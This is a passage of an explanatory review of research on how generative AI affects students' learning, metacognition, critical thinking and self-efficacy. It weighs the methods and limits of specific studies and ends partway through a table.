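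Chirikov found that the rise in grades was concentrated in courses where homework counted for more than 30% of the grade. In the other courses, the estimated effect was close to zero. If AI had helped students learn more, grades should also have risen in courses that relied on supervised exams. The share of oral presentations in a course, which AI can't give for the student, didn't predict any rise in grades. Chirikov also cites Hausman and colleagues, who found higher grades at an Israeli university in courses that assessed students at home.

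These results make it likely that AI improved the work students handed in more than it improved their knowledge. They don't show that students learned less. Grades in exam-based courses didn't clearly fall, but that doesn't rule out a decline in learning, because instructors can set easier exams or adjust grades to keep the usual share of As. To find out whether students knew less, researchers would need to give the same supervised test to students from before and after ChatGPT's release.

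### How much homework students outsource

The Chinese study gives the largest estimate of outsourcing, although this too is inferred. Non-users rarely finished an assignment in less than 50 minutes, so Strömberg and colleagues counted AI users who did as outsourcing at least some of their homework, and those who took less than 45 minutes as outsourcing all of it.

| AI users | Some or all homework outsourced | Homework fully outsourced |
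|---|---|---|
| All | 58% | 34% |
| After more than five months of use | 81% | 50% |

*The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) correctly applies the 50% figure to AI users after five months. Riley's original essay, an earlier version, mistakenly applies it to all students. A fifth of students had never used AI and many others had started recently, so the share of all students who fully outsourced their homework must have been below 40%.

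The ALEKS results don't show what share of students copied answers. A drop of about a quarter in average time could mean that some students copied nearly every answer, or that most students copied a few. A smaller study that Rismanchian and colleagues describe looked more closely at the work of 70 undergraduates and found that 20% relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course, and between 41% and 70% did so at least once. More than half of the students with clear signs of AI use denied it, which may help explain why surveys of American high-school students have found little change in self-reported cheating since ChatGPT's release.

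None of the three large studies recorded what students asked their chatbots, so they can't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of copied answers. The student with the bag of balls might paste in her exercise, spend two minutes reading why 5/8 becomes 4/7, and write down the solution. The Chinese records would show a short homework time and a high mark, as they would for a student who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

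Researchers need chat logs as well as exam results to distinguish a student who spent an hour questioning the chatbot about each step from one who spent the hour working alone and used AI only to check her answers. Contractor and Reyes had both and found that students who asked for explanations did better than those without AI, but they followed the students for only a week.

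## Recordings of study behaviour and confidence: effects on metacognition

Metacognition includes planning work, noticing mistakes and knowing when to ask for help. Marks and homework times don't show whether a student did these things, so researchers have to record students while they work. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that heavy or unreflective AI use "erodes metacognitive processes", including self-monitoring and calibration. If AI erodes these abilities, they should be weaker once people no longer have the AI, but most of the recordings show only what people do while they still have it.

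### What researchers can record

Suppose the student with the bag of balls has six probability exercises to do. Each part of metacognition could leave a different trace.

| Part of metacognition | What she might do | What researchers can record |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decides which exercises to do first | Whether she opens the instructions or a planning tool before starting |
| Monitoring | Notices that she doesn't know why 5/8 became 4/7 | A remark such as "I'm lost", or a return to an earlier page |
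| Checking | Asks herself whether the answer makes sense | Whether she goes back to the question before handing in her answer |
| Seeking help | Asks for a hint at the step where she is stuck | When she asks, and for how much |
| Judging her performance | Expects to get five out of six | Her predicted score, and her confidence in each answer |

Click logs are the easiest recordings to collect, because software can store every page view, scroll and keystroke without interrupting anyone. Researchers have to label the patterns, which involves some guesswork, because a student who reopens a question may be checking her answer or may have forgotten the question.

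In a think-aloud study, students say whatever goes through their minds as they work, and researchers sort the remarks. "That can't be right, it's bigger than one" would count as monitoring. This method comes closer to the thinking itself, but talking takes effort and may change how a student works. Confidence ratings capture only a student's judgement of her own performance, but researchers can compare them with her actual results.

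### The experiment behind "metacognitive laziness"

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, introduced the phrase after an experiment with 117 university students who were writing in English as a second language. The students had two hours to read some material and write an essay on education in 2035, then an hour to revise it. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, which had different help during the revision:

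- 35 students could chat with ChatGPT, which the researchers had restricted to giving advice on the task;
- 25 could chat with a human expert in academic writing;
- 27 had software that commented on grammar, style, originality and structure;
- 30 had no extra help.

The ChatGPT group's essays improved by about two marks more than those of any other group, including the group with the human expert. Some students in the ChatGPT group had copied ChatGPT's example sentences to match the marking scheme, which everyone could see. Students then took a ten-question test on AI in education, the subject of some of the reading, and another on AI in healthcare, to see whether they could transfer what they had learned. The groups did not differ significantly in knowledge gained or transferred. With about 30 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to half a standard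 deviation. The groups had also worked under the same conditions for two of the three hours.

Fan and colleagues define metacognitive laziness as depending on AI, leaving it to regulate one's learning, and connecting metacognitive steps less effectively to the task. They looked for it in click logs. For example, they counted opening and scrolling through the instructions or marking scheme as orientation, an attempt to understand what the task required.

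The counts show little sign of laziness. While revising, students with ChatGPT planned and monitored about as often as students with no help, and looked at the instructions and marking scheme more often. Only the group with the feedback software evaluated their work more than the group with no help.

The argument that ChatGPT made students lazy rests mainly on the order of their steps as they worked. Students with ChatGPT kept going back to it, while students with no help moved between their essay, the reading and the instructions. But the students with no help had no chatbot to go back to, so some difference was inevitable.

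The comparison with the human-expert group is fairer, because both groups had someone or something to chat with. Students with the expert moved more often than students with ChatGPT between writing and reading, and between reading the instructions and evaluating their work. Fan and colleagues highlighted differences of more than ten percentage points in how often students switched between activities, but did not report whether these could be due to chance. Students with ChatGPT more often went from planning to reading, which suggests that they were looking for something in particular and counts against laziness.

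Fan and colleagues say only that ChatGPT may trigger laziness, and they list the lack of a targeted measure of laziness as a limitation. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* suggests that handing planning and monitoring over to AI might also reduce students' intrinsic motivation. Fan and colleagues measured intrinsic motivation and found no significant difference between the groups.

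### Laziness or a sensible division of labour

The click log in this experiment would have recorded only that a student was using ChatGPT, so researchers would have to read the chats to find out how she was using it. One student might have checked her work by asking whether her second paragraph covered everything in the marking scheme. Another might have pasted in the same paragraph, typed "improve this" and copied the result.

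A student who does check less may still be dividing the work sensibly. Students with the human expert also read less during revision than students with no help, and few people would consider it lazy for a writer to consult an editor.

Whether a student should leave checking to an AI depends on how well the AI checks and whether she needs to learn to do it herself. Someone who only wants a polished letter can reasonably leave the proofreading to ChatGPT. A student preparing for a probability exam has to notice for herself that 5/8 × 5/8 is only right if the first ball goes back in the bag. Recordings of these two people's clicks could look the same.

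In Fan and colleagues' experiment, students who used ChatGPT for part of the work wrote better essays without any measurable loss of knowledge, which seems more like efficiency than laziness. But they didn't revise another essay without ChatGPT afterwards, so we don't know whether they would have checked it less carefully.

### Judging one's own score

Confidence ratings provide two measures of how well people judge their own performance. Suppose the student predicts that she will get five of her six exercises right without a chatbot but gets three. She has overestimated her score by two. She also rates her confidence in each answer after giving it.

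| Exercise | Result | Confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 90 |
| 2 | Right | 80 |
| 3 | Wrong | 70 |
| 4 | Right | 60 |
| 5 | Wrong | 50 |
| 6 | Wrong | 40 |

These ratings show her *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Pairing each of her three right answers with each of her three wrong ones gives nine pairs. She was more confident about the right answer in eight of them, all except the pair of exercises 3 and 4.

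Sensitivity = 8 / 9 ≈ 0.89

Guessing would give 0.5 on average. She expects too high a mark, but she has a good idea of which answers to check again.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) measured overestimation and sensitivity while people were using AI. In their first study, 246 American adults answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5.

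A second study added a group without AI and offered a bonus for accurate estimates:

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 245 | 207 |
| Estimated score (out of 20) | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Actual score | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Sensitivity | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People overestimated their scores by nearly four questions whether or not they had ChatGPT. The two groups' overestimates differed by 0.1 questions, with a margin of error of about 0.8. The headline of Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore stronger than this comparison supports.

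The first study seemed to show that AI made people more overconfident, but it had no control group of its own, so Fernandes and colleagues compared its participants with 3,543 people from an earlier study, who had not been offered a bonus. A weakness of the second study is that the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. People who rush probably overestimate their scores more than most, so including them would probably not have made AI look worse.

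Other answers from the first study suggest that people were partly overrating the chatbot. They thought ChatGPT would have got about 18 questions right on its own, but it averaged under 14. They also estimated how many they could have solved without it. The average estimate was 11.6, about two more than people in the earlier study had managed without AI. It was the same before and after the session, so 40 minutes with ChatGPT evidently hadn't made people overestimate themselves more.

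Participants who claimed more technical knowledge of AI judged their scores slightly less accurately, so learning how chatbots work may not be enough to improve calibration. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't cover learning. Their participants mostly judged what they had achieved with ChatGPT, whereas a student deciding when to stop revising must judge what she can do without it.

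### Predicting a score without AI

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested this second kind of judgement with 704 adults in the UK. Participants practised ten fraction problems, predicted how many of the next six they would get right without AI, and then answered those six, rating their confidence after each. During practice, most groups had an AI assistant that gave guidance but supplied a full answer only on request.

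Two of the groups also got short feedback after each problem. The feedback described how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. In two groups, participants earned fewer points for a right answer if the assistant had given it to them.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test score without AI |
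|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reduced points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

No two groups differed significantly in calibration (how well people predicted their own scores) or sensitivity (how well they knew which of their answers were right), so having used AI did not measurably change either.

The feedback seems to have made people less likely to keep asking for full answers. After asking for one, people who got feedback asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people who didn't. The feedback group also did somewhat better on the test, although the 95% range for that effect just includes zero. The feedback did not measurably improve people's calibration, or how well they predicted their scores.

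This was a mild test of AI's effects, because about 60% of the AI-only group never asked for a full answer. Participants in every group also saw the correct solution after each practice problem, so they got regular feedback on their performance. A student who copies her homework for a term may get no such feedback until the exam.

Evidence from students is mixed. In the small statistics course that Amanlou and colleagues studied, students who had used AI freely tended to be underconfident, while those without AI tended to be overconfident. But Turkish students who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less. They misjudged one lesson, which doesn't show that they had become worse at judging their own work in general.

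### Brain recordings of essay writers

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a study at the MIT Media Lab, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of reduced thinking in brain activity. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions while electrodes on their scalps recorded the brain's electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used neither. The researchers analysed *connectivity*, which is how closely the signals at different electrodes are statistically related.

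The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions, so those who had used ChatGPT wrote alone and those who had written alone used ChatGPT. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, says the results show "lingering effects" among the former ChatGPT users. Kosmyna and colleagues called the downside of relying on ChatGPT "cognitive debt".

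Only this fourth session tests whether the effects last, and it is the weakest part of the study. It had only eighteen participants, split between those who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided and those who switched the other way. The former ChatGPT users were also writing without help for the first time in the study, whereas the unaided group had already done so in three sessions. Any difference in the former ChatGPT users' brain activity may therefore reflect a lack of practice rather than a lost ability.

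Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that participants in the fourth session were writing on familiar topics, which could have changed their results whatever tool they used. To rule this out, the study needed groups that kept the same tool on a familiar topic. The study's paper also gives contradictory accounts of which of the two switching groups quoted their essays more accurately.

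Stanković and colleagues also criticise the rest of the study. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings, and it is unclear how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests would produce. The results also varied between types of brain wave, and in one type the ChatGPT group had, by one count, more significant connections than the unaided group.

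Even if the connectivity result is right, its meaning is uncertain. It suggests that people's brains were working differently while they used ChatGPT, as you would expect if the chatbot was writing some of the sentences. Stanković and colleagues note that weaker connectivity could also reflect shifts in attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation. The result reflects the task people were doing at the time, as does the lower mental effort that people reported with an unrestricted assistant in the CoMeT experiment. The connectivity result doesn't show brain damage or a lasting loss of ability.

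The other results don't show a loss of metacognition either. People who felt that an essay was less their own may have judged correctly, since ChatGPT had helped to write it. Their difficulty quoting from it is better evidence that they had processed the text less deeply, but remembering exact sentences is different from understanding an argument. The search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as the unaided group, so using an outside tool does not always make an essay harder to quote.

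### Using less metacognition or having less of it

A student who leaves the checking to a chatbot uses less metacognition on that piece of homework. This could plausibly weaken her metacognition over time, because checking takes practice, but the existing recordings don't show that it does. Researchers would have to show that, when working alone, she plans, checks or judges her own work less well than she would have if she hadn't used the chatbot.

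The closest evidence on students' own checking is that students in Darvishi and colleagues' study wrote poorer feedback after losing the software's prompts. But all the students had started with the prompts. Without a group that never had them, the study can't show whether the prompts weakened students' own checking or just failed to improve it.

There seems to be no comparable study of planning after months of using a chatbot. Researchers could randomly assign students to study with or without AI for a term, then record them all planning and revising an essay without AI and ask them to predict their marks. They would need the same measurements from before the term to tell whether any student had become worse or only improved less than the others.

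Reminding a random half of the students to check their work would also help. If those who had studied with AI checked as well as the others only when reminded, they would have lost the habit of checking but not the ability. A teacher could deal with that much more easily than with a lost ability, perhaps by putting a reminder at the top of the exam paper.

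## Surveys and tests of critical thinking

Many students fear that AI is weakening their critical thinking, the habit of analysing and evaluating claims before accepting them. Prothero (2026), in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, reports that nearly seven in ten American middle and high school students expressed this concern to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They may be right, but people can't easily tell whether their own reasoning has got worse. Researchers have also relied heavily on questionnaires. In the best-known surveys, people who use or trust AI more tend to report thinking less critically, but these surveys did not test their reasoning.

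### Tests, habits and effort

Researchers use the term *critical thinking* for results from three quite different kinds of question.

| Measure | Example | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Scored test | "Towns with more libraries have less crime. Would building libraries reduce crime?" | Whether the student can find the flaw in an argument |
| Rating of one's own habits | "How often do you compare several sources?" | How the student sees her usual behaviour |
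| Report of effort | "Did the chatbot make it easier to evaluate this report?" | How hard one task felt |

The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment is a scored test with 25 multiple-choice questions and 25 that people answer in their own words. People's ratings of their own habits are easier to collect but can be too high or too low. A student who has just learned how easily she can be deceived by sources may rate herself lower than before, because she now notices how often she doesn't check them. Effort is also a poor guide to ability, since someone who knows a subject well may spot a false claim in seconds.

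*From Critical Thinking to Passive Acceptance* distinguishes the ability to think critically from the disposition to do so. Scored tests mainly measure ability, because their questions prompt students to look for flaws. If AI made students less inclined to question what they read, but no less able to, their scores might stay the same.

### A survey of British adults

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the UK, recruited through social media. Those who used AI tools more reported less critical thinking. But only 28% of the respondents were students and 48% had doctorates, so they were very unlike a typical school or university class. Gerlich also defined AI tools broadly, including virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as well as chatbots.

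All eight critical thinking questions in Gerlich's published questionnaire ask people to rate themselves, although Gerlich describes the questionnaire as drawing on the Halpern assessment and refers to participants' scores on critical thinking assessments. One question asks how confident people are that they can tell fake news from real news, which is closer to self-efficacy. Four of the eight ask how people treat information from AI tools. Someone who distrusts AI will probably use it less and also say they question it more, which would produce a negative correlation between AI use and critical thinking scores even if AI had no effect on anyone's thinking.

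The strength of the link is also unclear. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Gerlich gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, without explaining the difference. The text also gives −0.49 for a single question about how often people evaluate their sources.

*Correction* (Gerlich, 2025) replaced a table that duplicated another and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. The corrected paper still has a table that is supposed to compare critical thinking at different levels of AI use but has no row for AI use. These faults are a good reason not to rely on the exact size of the correlation, though they don't show that it is false.

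Gerlich also interviewed 50 of the participants, and some said they felt they were losing their ability to think critically. As with the RAND students, this is evidence of what people fear, but nobody tested whether those fears were correct.

### How much effort office workers reported

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. (This is a different Lee from the one who analysed a course chatbot's responses.) The workers described 936 tasks they had done with AI. For each one, they said whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made mental activities such as analysing or evaluating ideas take more or less effort.

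Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. AI also shifted their critical thinking away from gathering information and producing text and toward checking the AI's output and adapting it to their needs.

Lee and colleagues asked about visible signs of critical thinking because people find it hard to observe the thinking itself. They point out that a worker who uses an AI's text unedited may have judged it carefully and decided it was good enough.

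News coverage was less careful. In *AI might already be warping our brains*, Berger (2025) covered the survey for *Fortune* under a headline that described people's judgement and critical thinking as "atrophied and unprepared". That phrase appears in the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues summarise Bainbridge's older argument that people who leave routine work to machines get too little practice to cope when something unusual happens. The survey didn't test whether this had happened to any of the workers.

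A worker who puts little thought into a routine email may be saving her effort for something more important, but a student is assigned an essay so that she does the thinking herself.

### Students who trust AI

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, did survey students. Between April and June 2025, 299 students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics at five North American universities rated their own habits on a five-point scale. Students who trusted AI more used it more routinely, and those who used it more routinely reported weaker habits of three kinds:

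| Habit | Difference for each additional SD of AI use |
|---|---|
| Reflection (monitoring one's own understanding) | −0.66 SD |
| Critical thinking | −0.41 SD |
| Need for understanding (wanting to know why something works) | −0.21 SD |

The largest difference is in reflection, which is part of metacognition, so the study is stronger evidence of a link with metacognition than with critical thinking. Students who were keen on technology, comfortable with risk and confident with computers were more prone to the pattern. Students with more experience with AI or at university were no less prone to it.

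Choudhuri and colleagues suspect that routine use of AI leads students to hand it problems automatically, without considering whether to think them through themselves. They acknowledge that a survey taken at one point in time can show only an association.

Findings from other studies are less uniform. Cai and Chen (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword*, distinguish college students who depend on AI in a shallow way from those who use it strategically as a learning tool. They conclude that how students use AI matters more for their cognitive growth than whether they use it. Yan, Fang and Zou (2026), in *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking*, call the evidence "sharply divided". Their survey of 421 Chinese undergraduates also relies on students' reports of their own skills.

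### The same correlation without any harm

Even if people rated themselves accurately, these correlations could arise without AI affecting anyone's thinking. Imagine 200 students who take a scored test of critical thinking in September, before any of them has used a chatbot. Half score 50 and half score 70. The weaker half find essays harder, so 80 of them become heavy users of AI, compared with 20 of the stronger half. In June they all retake the test, and each gets the same score as before.

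| June | Students scoring 50 | Students scoring 70 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI users | 80 | 20 | 54 |
| Other students | 20 | 80 | 66 |

AI didn't lower anyone's score, but a researcher who saw only the June results would find that heavy users scored 12 points lower. The correlation between heavy use and test scores would be −0.6, between Gerlich's two figures. Weak critical thinking led to heavy AI use, the reverse of the explanation in the headlines. Researchers call this *reverse causation*.

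A shared cause could produce the same table. Students who work long shifts, for example, might be too tired to question what they read and too short of time to write their own essays. They would use AI more and score lower, although neither caused the other. In Gerlich's survey, age could be a shared cause, since the youngest participants used AI most and had the lowest critical thinking scores. Gerlich's regression, a calculation meant to separate the influence of AI from that of other factors, includes education but doesn't list age.

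More elaborate statistics don't establish whether AI use weakens thinking. Gerlich estimates that cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to an outside tool, accounts for well over half of the link between AI use and critical thinking. In Choudhuri and colleagues' model, trust in AI leads to use, and use leads to weaker thinking habits. In both cases the researchers chose the direction of cause and effect before calculating. Because the data come from a single point in time, a model in which weak habits lead students to use AI might fit just as well.

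In the invented example, the September scores would show that the heavy users were already 12 points behind. Testing the same students twice therefore helps a lot with reverse causation. It helps less with shared causes that change during the year, such as a job that starts in January. Random assignment is the best protection against those.

### Scored tests of reasoning

Some researchers have replaced self-ratings with a scored test. In *Machine Learning for Predictive Evaluation of Students' Interactions with AI-Generated Content*, Dziubanovska and Maslii gave 210 economics students the Watson–Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, a standardised test, and asked how often they used AI and how they checked its answers. *Pengaruh Ketergantungan AI Generatif terhadap Kemampuan Berpikir Kritis Mahasiswa*, an Indonesian study of 362 university students, combined a 16-question test with a questionnaire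 about dependence on AI. Both studies measure ability better than the surveys do, but they tested students only once, so they can't rule out reverse causation.

*Trust and Cognitive Shifts (2026)* looked at behaviour instead. It gave 21 engineering students open-ended critical thinking tasks and examined how suggestions from AI tools influenced their decisions. This can show whether students accept a suggestion too readily while they can see it, but not whether they reason less well once it is gone.

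To show that using AI erodes students' critical thinking, researchers would need to test students without AI, randomly assign them to study with or without it for some months, and then test them again without it. They could also measure students' disposition to think critically by including a task that isn't labelled as a test of critical thinking, such as summarising an article that contains an obvious error, and counting how many students mention the error.

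Two of the short experiments come closest to testing critical thinking, and they had opposite results. In Liu and colleagues' reading experiment, people who had just used AI did worse on questions about how one writer would respond to another. At Middlebury, students who had been allowed to use AI wrote somewhat better essays a week later without it, although that result could be due to chance. Neither experiment used a standard test of critical thinking. Reading scores also depend on vocabulary and patience, and essay marks also depend on knowledge and style. The German study of 175 first-year students can't show whether using AI helps or harms critical thinking, because all of its groups used AI.

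### A retracted estimate of the benefits

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis of 51 ChatGPT studies in a Springer Nature journal. They reported an improvement of 0.46 SD in higher-order thinking, which includes critical thinking. An effect of that size would move an average student to about the 68th percentile. They also reported a gain of 0.87 SD in learning performance and recommended that schools use ChatGPT widely. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), other researchers cited the paper more than 500 times.

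The journal retracted it on 22 April 2026 after two researchers, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, raised concerns about discrepancies in the analysis and the editor lost confidence in its conclusions. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* lists numerous errors in copying data from the original studies, inconsistent reporting, and problems in the analysis. Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal about the retraction. The 0.46 figure is no longer valid evidence that ChatGPT improves critical thinking.

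Even with the copying errors corrected, the estimate would not have been reliable. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* examines how journals publish positive results more readily than disappointing ones. If ten teams test a chatbot that does nothing, a few will find a benefit by luck, and if only those few publish, the average of the published results will show a benefit. The paper found that adjusting for this bias greatly reduced Wang and Fan's effects and left no evidence of any benefit. This leaves open whether ChatGPT helps, harms or has no effect.

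The individual studies have problems that no adjustment can fix. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) checked whether students with and without ChatGPT otherwise had the same kind of teaching, practice and study time. Often they didn't, or the published description was too vague to tell. In a typical case, one group would get feedback on its arguments from ChatGPT and the other would get none. If the first group improved more, the reason may be that it got feedback at all, and a teacher's comments might have worked just as well.

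In some of the studies, students could use ChatGPT during the final test, which can make the results misleading. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people got more logic questions right with ChatGPT than others did without it, but this doesn't mean that ChatGPT made them better at logic.

Lawson and colleagues also found that 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 articles had already appeared in the review by Deng and colleagues, which found large benefits for learning. The two reviews therefore don't independently confirm each other. Of the 20 new articles, one duplicated another article, one had been retracted, one did not compare students with and without ChatGPT, and one was a meta-analysis.

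Other papers have these problems too. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, describes Patrick O'Neill's analysis of a sample of meta-analyses on AI in education, none of which "provided a valid basis for the claims they advanced".

The surveys that suggest harm rely on self-ratings, and so do many of the gains in higher-order thinking that Deng and colleagues reported. This weakens the evidence on both sides, so anyone who dismisses the gains on those grounds should be equally cautious about the harm.

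### Whether critical thinking has eroded

None of these studies shows that AI has eroded students' critical thinking. Erosion is plausible but largely untested, because the surveys can't separate cause from effect, and the experiments that took AI away either measured something other than critical thinking or were short.

The most direct reason to expect harm is lack of practice. A student who has a chatbot write her history essay doesn't have to decide which sources to believe or answer the best objection to her argument. She may also learn less history, which would make her worse at judging a chatbot's claims about it even if her general reasoning didn't suffer. Lee and colleagues found that workers had trouble improving an AI's answers on unfamiliar subjects, and students are unfamiliar with most of what they are studying.

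AI could also give students more practice at critical thinking. The workers in Lee and colleagues' survey put more effort into verifying information when they used AI. A history teacher could ask a class to find the mistakes in a chatbot's essay, so that students practise the checking they skip when they hand in such an essay as their own.

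## Self-efficacy after studying with AI

Self-efficacy is a belief, so asking students to rate themselves is the obvious way to measure it, though it is a poor way to measure critical thinking. But a student who agrees that she can do well in statistics may be picturing herself with a chatbot or without one, and it is hard to know which. This may be part of why survey results conflict even on whether students who depend on AI are more or less confident than others. The few randomized trials of access to AI found little or no change in self-efficacy.

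### Where confidence comes from

The psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the idea of self-efficacy in 1977 and traced it to four sources. The most important is *mastery experience*, succeeding at a task through one's own effort. People also gain confidence by watching others like themselves succeed, by hearing from someone they trust that they can do it, and by feeling calm instead of anxious. Bandura thought these beliefs mattered because people who expect to succeed try harder and keep going longer.

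For the student with the bag of balls, mastery would mean working out for herself why 5/8 becomes 4/7. A chatbot can offer something like the other three sources of self-efficacy by showing her a solution, telling her she is doing well and calming her down the night before an exam. But the chatbot is an intimidating model to compare herself with. Schotter, Kawas and colleagues (2025) warn in *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* that having fifth-graders compare their writing with ChatGPT's might harm their confidence.

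Given the role of mastery, AI could either raise or lower self-efficacy, and *Effect of GenAI Dependency on University Students' Academic Achievement* describes both effects. If a chatbot helps a student finish an exercise she would otherwise have abandoned, the success may make her more willing to attempt the next one. If she thinks the chatbot did the work, correct answers give her no evidence of her own ability, and she may come to feel that she can't manage without it. Ren, Stephens and Lee (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Learners' Self-Efficacy*, suggest that direct answers can deprive students of a source of self-efficacy in this way.

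Which prediction comes true depends on whether the student credits herself or the tutor for her success. Fading should help, because once the tutor only tells her to "try it", she can hardly credit the tutor for her answer.

### "I can do this", with or without AI

Questionnaires mix three beliefs: "I can do this", "I can do this with AI" and "I can do this without AI". Suppose the student rates her confidence from 0 to 100 before and after a term of studying with a chatbot:

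| Question | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Can you solve two-draw problems with a chatbot? | 60 | 95 |
| Can you solve two-draw problems without one? | 50 | 50 |
| Can you solve two-draw problems? | 50 | 80 |

A researcher would report a large gain in self-efficacy from the first question alone, but none from the second alone. The answer to the third depends on what the student happened to imagine, so the 30-point gain is hard to interpret.

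Real questionnaires vary in the same way. *The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students* (Zhang, 2026) used an item that comes close to the belief about working without AI: "I believe that I can achieve satisfactory academic performance through my own efforts." *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) included the item "I think I will receive a good grade in this class." A student could agree with the second item because she understands the material or because she expects a chatbot to help with the homework.

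Schotter and colleagues asked 31 students at an American university about several of these beliefs. The students spent half a semester on tasks such as essays, coding and photo editing without AI, then did similar tasks with it. They filled in two questionnaires rating their ability to write academic texts, which were identical except that one added the phrase "while having access to generative AI tools".

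| Confidence in | Change during the AI half of the course (SD) |
|---|---|
| Using AI to help reach a goal | +0.63 |
| Creative media work | +0.43 |
| Academic writing | +0.31 |
| Academic writing with access to AI | +0.23 |

Only the first two changes were larger than chance would easily explain. The course had no comparison group, so students might have gained as much confidence from another half-semester of ordinary teaching. But the table shows how much the answer depends on the question, even for the same students over the same weeks.

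### Trials that measured self-efficacy

The most favourable estimate comes from Ren and colleagues, who pooled 23 studies published between 2005 and early 2025. AI raised self-efficacy by an average of 0.76 SD, enough to move an average student to about the 78th percentile. However, the studies included educational robots and older tutoring programs, so this is not an estimate for chatbots. Sixteen studies found a clear increase, two found a clear decrease and five found neither. Chance accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between results, so the effect of any particular tool could differ considerably from the average.

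Results also differ within subjects. *A systematic review of research on large language models for computer programming* (2025) cites Yilmaz and Yilmaz (2023), who found that AI increased students' confidence in programming, but Ren and colleagues found no clear effect across the engineering studies they pooled. They also cite a study of English learners whose speaking and self-efficacy both improved. Schotter and colleagues describe an online prompt-writing course whose students reported more confidence in academic English. Those students rated their starting level only after finishing the course, so they may have remembered it as lower than it was.

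*AI Tutors in Higher Education* reports on a larger trial, a semester-long randomized experiment with about 450 undergraduates, some taught in person and others online. The AI tutor looked up approved course material before answering. Surveys and tests before and after the experiment showed no significant effect on self-efficacy, interest, engagement or achievement. If few students used the tutor much, as happened in Maryland, the result is weak evidence about the effects of regular use.

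At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes asked students how skilled or effective they had felt while learning about their topic. Access to AI raised the average by 0.06 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Students with access enjoyed the task somewhat more.

*Self-Efficacy and Favorability Shape Learning from Tutoring Systems and Paper Practice* (2026) reports that brief use of tutoring software did not change students' self-efficacy, and suggests that one session may be too short to change a belief that people build through repeated success. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), people with full AI help rated their writing self-efficacy 20 points higher than people without AI. But this was a pilot with 13 participants, only two of whom worked without AI, so it provides almost no evidence about the effect.

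One short experiment did find a clear increase, though in confidence about using AI. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) tested a 45-minute lesson, with guided practice, on getting AI to write programs. Confidence in prompting rose by about 2.2 points out of 10 in the control group, which also had instruction, and by 1.3 points more with the new lesson. The new lesson did not measurably improve students' performance on the programming tasks, though with only about 55 students, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the extra confidence evidently wasn't a reliable sign of extra skill.

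### Autonomy in two physics trials

Autonomy is the ability to take charge of one's own learning, for example by setting goals and checking progress. It differs from self-efficacy, since a student may be sure she can do physics but still wait for someone to tell her what to revise. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, ran two five-week randomized trials at a Chinese high school and analysed 387 students in all. They measured autonomy with questionnaires and physics achievement with the school's regular exams.

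In the first trial, students had to report the physics problems they got wrong. For two groups, the system sent each problem back two days later and again after a week, along with the workbook's answers. One of these groups also got AI-written hints. A control group got nothing back. The school banned electronic devices in classrooms, so everything arrived on paper. In the second trial, students could ask for AI help. One group chose between hints, explanations and extra problems, while an algorithm chose for another group.

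| Help | Outcome (SD) | Lowest third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
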